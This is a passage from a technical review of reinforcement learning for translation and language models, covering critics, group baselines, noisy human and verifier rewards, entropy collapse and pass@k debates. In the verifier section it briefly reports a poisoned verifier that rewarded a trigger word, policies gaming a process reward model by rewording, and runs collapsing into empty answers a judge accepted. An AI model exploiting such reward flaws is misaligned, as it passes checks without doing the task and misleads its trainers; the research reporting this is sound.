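A critic, like PPO's value model, is a network that predicts future reward. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016), the critic predicts the final score that would follow from each word the model could write next. The update can then cover the whole vocabulary instead of only the sampled word, which greatly reduces the noise. But if the critic's predictions are wrong, the gradient is wrong on average too, and more sampling doesn't correct it.

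The method needed several additions to work. The critic received the reference translation as an input and learned from intermediate rewards, calculated as the change in BLEU after each word. A penalty kept it from wildly overestimating the value of rare words. A slowly updated copy of the critic supplied its training targets, and training did not work at all without this copy.

On the TED translation data that Ranzato and colleagues used, with greedy decoding, cross-entropy training scored 19.33 BLEU, REINFORCE with a simple baseline scored 20.92, and the full critic method scored 21.66. REINFORCE scored highest, at 22.24, when it used the critic's predictions only as a baseline. Using the critic this way avoids the bias, provided the baseline does not depend on the word just sampled. On a much larger English–French dataset, the full critic method scored higher than REINFORCE with the critic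 as baseline, 30.85 to 29.83, when both were combined with some cross-entropy training. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that noisy updates had helped prevent overfitting on the small dataset. If so, test scores on that dataset would be a poor guide to gradient quality.

The reference translation seems to have mattered a great deal. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tried a similar critic without access to references and could not get reasonable results. They switched to a simpler critic that predicts one average reward for the text so far, and used this prediction as the baseline.

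The value network in PPO is a critic of this simpler kind. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested one by sampling five next steps from the same point in a solution and checking whether the network gave the best step the highest value. It did little better than chance for most of training. Yet the network looked well trained by the usual statistical measure, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variance in returns. The network and its optimizer also took up 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

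PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much it relies on these predictions. At $\lambda=1$ the advantage uses the reward the rollout received, which has the most noise and the least bias. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, trained Llama-7B on dialogue with several values of $\lambda$. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$. They argue that noise is a smaller problem for a pretrained language model than for a randomly initialized one, because the pretrained model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each position.

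### The 2018 comparison, and what replaced it

Wu, Tian and colleagues had already proposed that explanation for translation models in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They compared the techniques of the time on three tasks with up to 24 million sentence pairs, running each setting at least five times. All the models were Transformers, which were stronger than the recurrent networks used in earlier experiments.

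| Training (test BLEU) | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Reward, outputs from beam search | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
| Reward, sampled outputs | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| Sampled, with reward shaping | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Sampled, shaping and a learned baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |
| Sampled, shaping and 30% cross-entropy | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

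Wu and colleagues found that sampling worked better than beam search, which keeps the most probable partial translations and so produces outputs that resemble one another. Reward shaping, which rewards each word by the change in BLEU it causes, added 0.01 or 0.02 points. The learned baseline, which required its own network and 20,000 steps of preparation, changed the scores by +0.02, −0.04 and +0.01. They concluded that the gradient was less noisy than people had assumed. However, they inferred this from BLEU, and their reward training gained less than half a point in total before they mixed in cross-entropy, so they were unlikely to see a clear benefit from any technique.

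This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers then typically sampled one translation per sentence and trained a small network to estimate the baseline. They now compute the baseline from a group of rollouts, as in GRPO. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, that DeepSeek-R1 popularized combining GRPO with verifiers and that verifier-based rewards now underlie most open reasoning models.

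Leave-one-out, or RLOO, is the cleanest version of the idea. The baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

With rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the first rollout's baseline is 0.5 and its advantage 0.4. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four, 0.6, which leaves 0.3. Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the rollout it judges. The damage is slight, because it only multiplies every advantage by $(G-1)/G$, here three quarters. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation does introduce a real bias.)

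A group baseline requires generating several texts per prompt, but each of them also contributes to the update. In Ahmadian and colleagues' summarization experiments, GPT-4 preferred RLOO's output to the reference summary 77.9 percent of the time with four rollouts per prompt, compared with 70.7 percent for a running-average baseline and 67.6 percent for PPO. Some of RLOO's lead may come from the extra rollouts. PPO needs up to four models in memory, one more than RLOO.

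### Giving credit to individual steps

A group baseline does not help with credit assignment, because all the tokens in a rollout still share one advantage. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) estimates the value of each partial solution by sampling nine continuations and averaging their rewards. The difference between the values before and after a step becomes the advantage for every token in that step. The estimate is noisy but has no systematic error, at least if restarting the model from a partial text is equivalent to continuing the original generation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that this is not guaranteed, because feeding the text back in can put the model in a slightly different internal state.

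VinePPO needs about 90 continuations for a ten-step solution, and the update trains on none of them. Generating them made each training step up to twice as slow as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. It was also more accurate than GRPO and RLOO by the end of training on both mathematics datasets tested.

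Ahmadian and colleagues, however, found no benefit in modelling partial texts. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Dialogue answers from their RLOO-trained model averaged about 60 tokens, and a reward model gave each one a graded score. In mathematics, a single step can decide whether a solution is correct, and the reward is only 0 or 1.

Process rewards avoid the need for continuations by training a model to score each step directly. *DTCA* (2026) lists this among the main approaches to assigning finer credit in models that write from left to right. However, someone has to label the steps, and the scoring model makes its own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set of step ratings. In one experiment they describe, rewording a policy's answers removed 43 percent of the reward it had gained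 from a process reward model.

### When people disagree about a translation

So far the reward has been exact. If a rater instead scores the same two outputs, worth 10 and 9, and each score varies randomly around its true value with a standard deviation of 3, the gradient with the baseline of 9.5 still averages 0.25, but its standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.5. Averaging 36 samples reduces that standard deviation to 0.25, the size of the signal. No baseline can remove this noise, because it changes unpredictably with each rating.

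Human ratings can be at least that noisy. Nguyen and colleagues studied 7,200 translations that several crowdworkers had scored for adequacy. An individual rater could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation that averaged 50 out of 100, though raters agreed more about very good and very bad translations. The researchers then simulated human ratings by adding random variation of this size to BLEU scores, rounding them to a few grades, and skewing them to imitate harsh or lenient raters. Realistic levels of each distortion did not significantly reduce what the model learned.

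Real user ratings have worked less well than simulated ones. An e-commerce company's translation system failed to improve from 148,000 user ratings, on a five-star scale, of about 70,000 product titles. The same methods had worked with simulated ratings in that domain, so the researchers suspected the real ratings were the problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites this case as evidence that real noise can prevent learning completely, and the simulations of Nguyen and colleagues as a sign of how badly translation systems can cope with noise. The results may differ partly because simulated errors are independent from one rating to the next, while users who misunderstand the task, or who rate the product instead of the translation, repeat the same error.

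Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, followed up by measuring how reliable ratings are under better conditions. University students fluent in German and English judged 800 translations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between raters was only 0.23 for five-point ratings and 0.24 for choosing the better of two translations. Raters were also not very consistent when they judged the same item again, averaging 0.40 for five-point ratings and 0.51 for comparisons, a difference that was not statistically significant.

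Some of the disagreement was systematic, since some people give lower marks than others. Rescaling each person's ratings to the same mean and spread raised agreement on the five-point task to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent of the 16 raters raised it to 0.51. Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a model to predict the rescaled ratings and used its predictions as rewards, which improved translation by more than 1 BLEU. This gain came from only 800 rated translations, which suggests that reliability matters more than volume, although the students' task also differed from the shoppers' in other ways.

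### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers avoid human inconsistency but make errors of their own. A false negative rejects a correct answer, for instance because the model wrote 0.5 and the answer key has 1/2. A false positive accepts a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi give a simple formula for errors that strike at random. If the verifier accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average reward is

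$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group baseline cancels the constant $\rho^+$, so what remains is the true signal multiplied by $J$. Learning should slow down as $J$ falls, stop at zero and go backwards below it.

On the MATH-500 benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.50. Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics. On general science questions, they recognized only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers.

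Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, which makes $J$ 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still went from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. Some models have improved even with entirely random rewards, so such scores may overstate how much error a model tolerates. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Plesner and colleagues found that the distribution of errors also matters. Flipping all the rewards in up to 15 percent of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping the rewards of 10 percent of individual rollouts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

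Systematic errors depend on something in the question or the answer, and more data does not average them out. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on simple arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean verifier. The outcome depends on how often the model already produces the trigger and how much reward the trigger brings. Another trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect because it brought too little reward.

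A model can't exploit every systematic error in the reward. Weak tests for short Python problems inflated the training reward but left accuracy on stricter tests unchanged, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps. Wrong answer keys do more harm. Replacing 10 percent of the keys with the model's own typical mistakes lowered average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

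The distinction matters for repairs because training can correct the gradient for random mistakes if the error rates are known. One such method estimates the rate of false negatives by sending about a tenth of the rule checker's rejections to a small verifier. It raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test with formatting errors. It failed on the wrong answer keys even when given the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels worked there. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy use a Qwen model.

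### The same recipe, run again

Researchers can see the combined effect of this randomness by repeating a run with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as data order. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a standard deviation over three seeds of less than 0.5 percentage points for code models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 for those with 7 billion. *DAGent* (2026), which trained research agents, reports less than 1.6 points, and no seed reversed its ranking of GRPO and a modified version.

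The starting model can change the spread. In *PRIOR* (2026), the same GRPO recipe on the same vision-language model had a standard deviation of 0.19 points after one form of supervised training and 1.08 after another. On one chart-reading benchmark, the second figure rose to 3.36. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) found spreads of mostly 1 to 3 points and at worst 6.9, but AI agents ran the training in that study, so their decisions also varied.

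Some of this variation comes from sources other than the policy gradient. Across five seeds, *SD-Search* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.8 points for two reward-trained search models and 0.7 for a supervised one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated otherwise identical training runs and found about twice as much variation as the error bars papers usually report, which cover only the choice of test questions. That choice also adds a lot of error when tests are small. Verma describes a ranking based on 36 test questions that changed when the test grew to 500. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500.

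If scores vary across runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a 2-point improvement could well be chance. Averaging can also obscure runs that failed outright. Li and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, trained a model ten times on mathematics problems, using a language model to judge each answer right or wrong. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

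## Limited exploration: why the model reinforces what it already prefers

Sampling more rollouts makes the gradient less noisy, but every rollout still comes from the model. If the model almost never writes a certain good translation, training can almost never reward it. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) argued that reward training can therefore fix a mistake only when the model was already close to producing the correct output. Kiegeland and Kreutzer disputed this in 2021, and researchers now debate much the same question about language models.

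### The argument, premise by premise

Pretrained translation models are peaky: at most positions they put most of the probability on a few tokens out of tens of thousands. This helps them write fluently, but reward training draws only a small number of samples from those same predictions. According to Choshen and colleagues, training usually uses 1 to 20 samples per context and 1 to 100 passes over the data. With one sample in each of 30 passes, a token with a probability of 0.01 has about a 26 percent chance of being sampled at least once. Even this overestimates the chance, because it assumes that the model produces the same preceding words each time.

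The tokens that do get sampled usually receive some reward. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline, training pushes up the probability of every sampled token with a non-zero reward, including mediocre ones. Choshen and colleagues predicted that the most likely tokens would gain probability early in training whether or not they were the best, and called this the peakiness effect. REINFORCE follows the true gradient on average, so better tokens should eventually overtake them, but that could take far longer than any real training run.

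Two tokens are enough to see the effect. Suppose A has a probability of 0.9, B has 0.1, and every output earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, the updates are:

| Sampled token | How often | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 10% | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

On average, nine updates in ten sample A and make it more likely, and the tenth samples something else and cancels the other nine. In translation training, the model may never sample an alternative, because each context appears only a few times. If a context appears five times, the chance of sampling only A is 59 percent.

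If B earns 2 while A still earns 1, the average update favours B, raising its logit by 0.09, but nine updates in ten still favour A. Subtracting a baseline of 1.1, the expected reward, makes every update favour B. But sampling A then lowers A's logit by only 0.01, while sampling B raises B's by 0.81, so nine tenths of the average update still comes from the one sample in ten that is B.

### How far the best token has to climb

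Choshen and colleagues tested the prediction on a simplified model that picks a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715. The starting logits came from a real translation model. The best token had a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most likely had a reward of 1, and all others had a reward of 0.

The best token became the most likely one within 100,000 steps if it started in second place, but not if it started third or fourth. When it started lower, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, the estimated length of an entire translation training run. Over 100,000 steps, entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, fell from about 3 to 0.001, so the model became practically deterministic. Even a single step with a constant reward lowered entropy from 2.9 to 2.85 on average. Minimum risk training also succeeded when the best token started second and struggled when it started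 third or lower, though it made the distribution only a little more peaked.

The simulation was easier than real training in some respects, because the reward had no noise, the model faced the same choice at every step, and the learning rate was about a thousand times the usual one (smaller rates produced no improvement). It was also harder in some respects, because a real model shares weights across contexts, so learning in one can help in another. The simulated rewards were also never negative, and Choshen and colleagues mention that training converged faster when they centred the rewards around zero.

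Choshen and colleagues then trained a German–English model with BLEU as the reward. Its average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, which, if computed with natural logarithms, is like going from about 31 equally likely tokens to about 17. Before reward training, the model ranked the reference token first in about two thirds of contexts. In roughly half of the rest, the reference token was outside the top three and, judging by the simulation, unlikely to reach first place. After training, somewhat more reference tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, but the rest of the top ten showed little consistent change. They concluded that gains from reward training in translation probably come either from adjusting the model's few likeliest tokens, which reranking might do more easily, or from effects unrelated to the reward. They suspected unrelated effects in their own runs, partly because a constant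 reward changed the ranks in a similar way.

The rank analysis probably overstates how often the model was wrong, because it counts only the reference token as correct. A model that prefers "purchase" where the reference has "buy" is marked wrong. BLEU has the same bias, though, so the analysis gives a fair picture of what the model was supposed to learn from this reward.

### Sampling at a higher temperature

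Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied that exploration can be adjusted by dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before sampling. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. For the pair of tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1.2 raises the chance of sampling the less likely token to 0.14, and a temperature of 0.8 lowers it to 0.06.

The first experiment gave rewards on the same data that the model had trained on. The probability of the most likely token rose by 17 percent at a temperature of 1.2, by 25 percent at the default temperature of 1, and by 30 percent at 0.8. Greedy BLEU was 33.88, 33.84 and 33.80, respectively. Peakiness varied a lot while quality hardly changed, which seems inconsistent with the idea that peakiness produces the gains. But the total gain over the pretrained model was less than half a point, so this test could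 not have detected much.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also counted how many reference tokens sat at each rank before and after training. A higher temperature moved more of them out of the lowest rank group, and so did a baseline, which lets the update lower the probability of bad samples. They took this as proof that tokens can move up in rank. This does not fully answer the objection, because Choshen and colleagues had allowed that tokens might climb from very low ranks to middling ones, and pointed out that this would not change what the model writes.

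The results in a new domain gave the reply less support. More exploration lowered BLEU there, from 23.8 at a temperature of 0.8 to 22.6 at 1 and 21.6 at 1.2, even though the model had most to learn and so should have gained most from exploring. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute this to the model's unfamiliarity with the data. A wider search on unfamiliar data probably finds mostly bad translations, and raw BLEU gives even those a small positive reward. Those rewards may not fully explain the drop, though, because with a baseline a temperature of 0.95 still beat 1.05, by 24.9 to 24.5. Exploration helps only when it finds something better than the model's current choice, and random variation on a weak model's output seldom does.

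### Entropy collapse in language models

The same narrowing appears when developers train language models with verifiers. In a search agent that Verma trained, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* (2025) that in their first GRPO runs, some groups of answers became nearly identical. Identical answers earn identical rewards, which leaves the group without a training signal.

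Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a regular relation between entropy $H$ and test performance $R$ in runs that took no measures to preserve entropy:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the run. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. With invented values of $a=0.2$ and $b=0.8$, lowering entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises performance from 0.26 to 0.47, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 adds only 0.02. Cui and colleagues concluded that such runs improve performance by using up entropy and stall when it runs out.

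They also explained why entropy falls. If an update changes each token's logit by a small amount $\Delta z_y$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim p}\big(\log p(y),\,\Delta z_y\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the update raises tokens that are already likely. In the earlier example, the two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If only the likely token earns a reward, the average update raises its logit by 0.09 and lowers the other by 0.09, so entropy falls by about 0.036 from 0.325. If only the unlikely token earns a reward, entropy rises by the same amount. A model that has learned anything useful usually prefers good tokens, so the first case should be more common, which would partly explain why entropy falls. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was mostly positive throughout training.

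This makes it less clear that low entropy is itself harmful. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) switched on an entropy bonus whenever the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run. So performance can improve without a loss of entropy, which is compatible with the formula because the formula describes runs without such a bonus. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a larger entropy bonus was also associated with better test results.

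Entropy is a poor measure of ability, however. During the mathematics training that Jin and colleagues studied, entropy's correlation with accuracy was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, 0.63 on instruction following and 0.09 on MATH-500. Calibration worsened more consistently. Training made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the difference in confidence between them, and models from runs that lost more entropy were more overconfident.

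Entropy can also rise too much. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, point out that when failures dominate a group, most of the update lowers the probability of the sampled tokens. Without enough successes to reinforce, the freed probability spreads across the vocabulary. Their method gives successes extra weight and looks for more by having the model diagnose a failed attempt and restart from the point where it went wrong. The model then trains on the corrected attempt without the diagnosis.

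### Letting unlikely tokens rise faster

*DAPO* attributes part of the collapse to GRPO's clipping, which usually limits the increase in a token's probability to 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops being reinforced once it reaches 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore restrains only the unlikely tokens that exploration depends on.

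The remedy is to raise the upper limit to 28 percent. A token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one batch, and the growth compounds. If every batch raised the token's probability to the limit, it would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. The lower limit stays at 20 percent because loosening it would let the update drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. Jin and colleagues found that a looser upper limit prevented the collapse, while a looser lower limit produced the worst collapse of all their clipping variants.

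The effect of asymmetric clipping on accuracy is less clear. In the *DAPO* experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38. The full sequence of techniques raised the score from 30 to 50, and the last one, discarding groups without a signal, added 8 points. *DAPO* added the techniques one after another, so the gain from each might have been different in another order. Clipping also cannot fully explain the limited exploration, because it has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch.

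Cui and colleagues restrained the tokens with the highest covariance directly, either by excluding some of them from the update (Clip-Cov) or by adding a KL penalty to them alone (KL-Cov). verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of a training library, gives average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
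| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The higher limit raised the larger model's AIME 2024 score from 21.8 to 35.6 but lowered its MATH-500 score from 84.2 to 77.2. Keeping more options open seems to matter most on hard problems, where the model's first preference is more often wrong.

### Why maximizing expected reward narrows the output

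All these remedies treat narrowing as a side effect of how training samples and clips. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it comes from the objective itself and would occur with perfect sampling. For a model that chooses among whole answers, the exact gradient makes the ratio of two answers' probabilities change as

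$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the average reward. The advantage appears multiplied by the answer's own probability. So if two answers are equally good and better than average, the more common one gets the bigger push, which makes it more common still.

Suppose answers A and B are both correct, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.5 goes to a wrong answer. Both have an advantage of 0.5, but A's logit rises at a rate of 0.15 and B's at 0.10. If training continues this way until the model is right 95 percent of the time, A's probability reaches about 0.69 and B's about 0.26. Their ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.7, even though both answers earn the same reward.

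The example suggests that the eventual collapse onto one answer, which Sinha and colleagues call inevitable, is less of a problem than it sounds, at least when several answers are equally good. As wrong answers disappear, both advantages approach zero and the narrowing slows, so most of the gain in accuracy comes long before B vanishes. Adding a KL penalty also changes the objective to one whose optimum preserves the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers.

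The proposed correction divides each reward by the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. If answers A and B both earn a reward of 1, and A appears five times in a group of eight and B once, A's reward becomes 1.6 and B's becomes 8. In theory, the model then settles on probabilities proportional to the original rewards. On a small grid world with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. However, a model that samples in proportion to reward would choose an answer worth 0.5 over one worth 1 a third of the time. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, the correction also scales every correct rollout equally, so it does not encourage different routes to that answer.

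*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) adopts the same explanation. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing to the reverse KL divergence that these methods minimize. This divergence penalizes a model for producing outputs that are rare under the target distribution, but only weakly for leaving out part of that distribution. A model that cannot match the whole target therefore tends to settle on one region of it.

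The feedback loop is most direct when the model supplies its own reward. Some methods use no answer key and instead reward each rollout for agreeing with the majority of its group. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyzes this for a question with two possible answers and three rollouts. If one answer has probability $p$, the average push on its logit is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. Training therefore strengthens whichever answer is already more likely, whether or not it is correct. Sharing weights between questions makes this worse, because every question can reinforce a tendency that affects all answers. This may explain an earlier finding that Ding cites, in which such training was stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. In extreme cases, models trained this way gave the same answer to every problem.

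### New abilities or sharper old ones?

If training mostly reinforces what a model already does, it may not add any abilities. Researchers usually examine this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the expected value is $1-(1-p)^k$. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
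| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reward training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 0.90 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

Average accuracy has almost tripled, yet the model has lost a problem that it used to solve now and then.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

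A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level questions. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This narrowed the gap between the two models only slightly, so lost randomness is only part of the explanation. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat the base model at every $k$ they tested. This fits the exploration argument, because those solutions come from outside the model's own distribution.

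Longer training might still overcome this limit, and the ProRL paper reported that it did. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) tested this by comparing 20 released models, including ProRL v2, with the models they started from. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more reliably, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, about five held up when Yang resampled or read the solutions. ProRL v2's whole gain on physics, at the 8,000-token limit it had trained under, came from finishing within that limit. Eight attempts is a small sample for judging what a model cannot do, but more attempts would most likely have made the last part even smaller.

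In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a run that had apparently levelled off rose from 0.300 to 0.408 accuracy after another 2,000 steps, so stopping early can hide progress. The paper also examines 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after reward training. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 samples, but these were not hard cases, since it already succeeded in 23.5 percent of single attempts.

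Reward training may do more than sharpen the model's existing preferences. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had an untrained 4-billion-parameter model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from reward training. Simply forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain. A method that only sharpens the untrained model's distribution produced no consistent gain on these problems. Reward training had evidently changed which token the model preferred at a few important points, and each change redirected everything the model wrote afterwards. The combination of the two models also solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with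 61.4 percent for the trained model alone, so the accuracy gain does not require narrowing the model's range of solutions as much as ordinary training does.

The best evidence that training adds abilities comes from tasks with many steps. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after three rounds of training, did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. This does not directly contradict Yue and colleagues, who saw base models overtake trained ones at hundreds of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new abilities by improving small steps the model can already manage, which makes long combinations of them possible. If a solution needs ten steps and each succeeds half the time, the model completes it about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Given 100 attempts, the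 model would go from usually failing the problem to solving it easily, even though training only sharpened steps it could already do.

Part of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts a model may take and still count as able to solve a problem. A model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could already produce any solution, and training could never add a new one. At the numbers of attempts tested so far, most gains in mathematics seem to come from better use of existing abilities. The pass@k comparisons by Yue and colleagues and the 20 pairs in Yang's study cover open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the result extends to the largest systems or to agents that learn from long interaction with their surroundings.

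## Does the reward cause the improvement?

If reward training mostly strengthens what a model already prefers, it might work just as well with a meaningless reward. Choshen and colleagues tested this in German–English translation experiments. The model's test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a reward based on BLEU, and to 30.72 when every output received a reward of 1.

### A reward fixed at 1

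The result is odd because a constant reward does not favor any output over another. The average gradient is zero, and individual updates only make the model drift and concentrate its probability on fewer outputs.

The BLEU reward, by contrast, was fairly detailed. To score a word, Choshen and colleagues had the model finish the sentence 20 times and averaged the BLEU of the results. They also tried several other reward functions, which ended between 30.73 and 30.84. The best beat the constant reward by only 0.12 points.

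They gave four reasons for doubting that the reward caused the improvement. The constant reward worked as well as the real one. In their simulations, training seldom made the best token the most likely one in a realistic number of steps. When they subtracted a constant from the BLEU reward to bring its average to zero, the model stopped learning, although centring the reward had sped up learning in the simulations. Finally, the trained model was peakier, meaning that it put more probability on its most likely tokens, and this can raise scores by itself. Caccia and colleagues found in 2018 that lowering a language model's sampling temperature, which also makes its output distribution peakier, brought gains similar to those of adversarial training, in which a generator learns to fool a second network that tries to recognize machine-written text.

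The constant reward and the failed baseline are the strongest evidence, because they come from real translation training. The simulations show only that learning from the reward can be slow. The temperature finding may not apply to translation, because it concerns text generated by random sampling, and translation systems usually search for a probable output instead. In random sampling, a lower temperature produces fewer unlikely words. But changing the temperature never changes which token is most likely, so a greedy translation stays the same. Beam search output can change a little, because beam search compares the probabilities of whole partial translations.

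### Rewards in a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the comparison with two German–English models. They pretrained one on about 159,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT14, a collection of TED talks, and the other on 3.9 million pairs from WMT15, a dataset for news translation. They then trained both models further with BLEU rewards on the TED talks, which only the first had been pretrained on. The table gives BLEU on held-out talks at beam size 5, averaged over three runs for each kind of further training.

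| Training | Familiar domain | New domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward of 1 | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward with a running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the references | – | 29.38 |

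In the familiar domain, no method gained much more than half a point. In the new domain, the BLEU rewards beat the constant reward by far more than chance could explain. Minimum risk training gained about three quarters as much as supervised training, even though its model learned about the reference translations only through scores.

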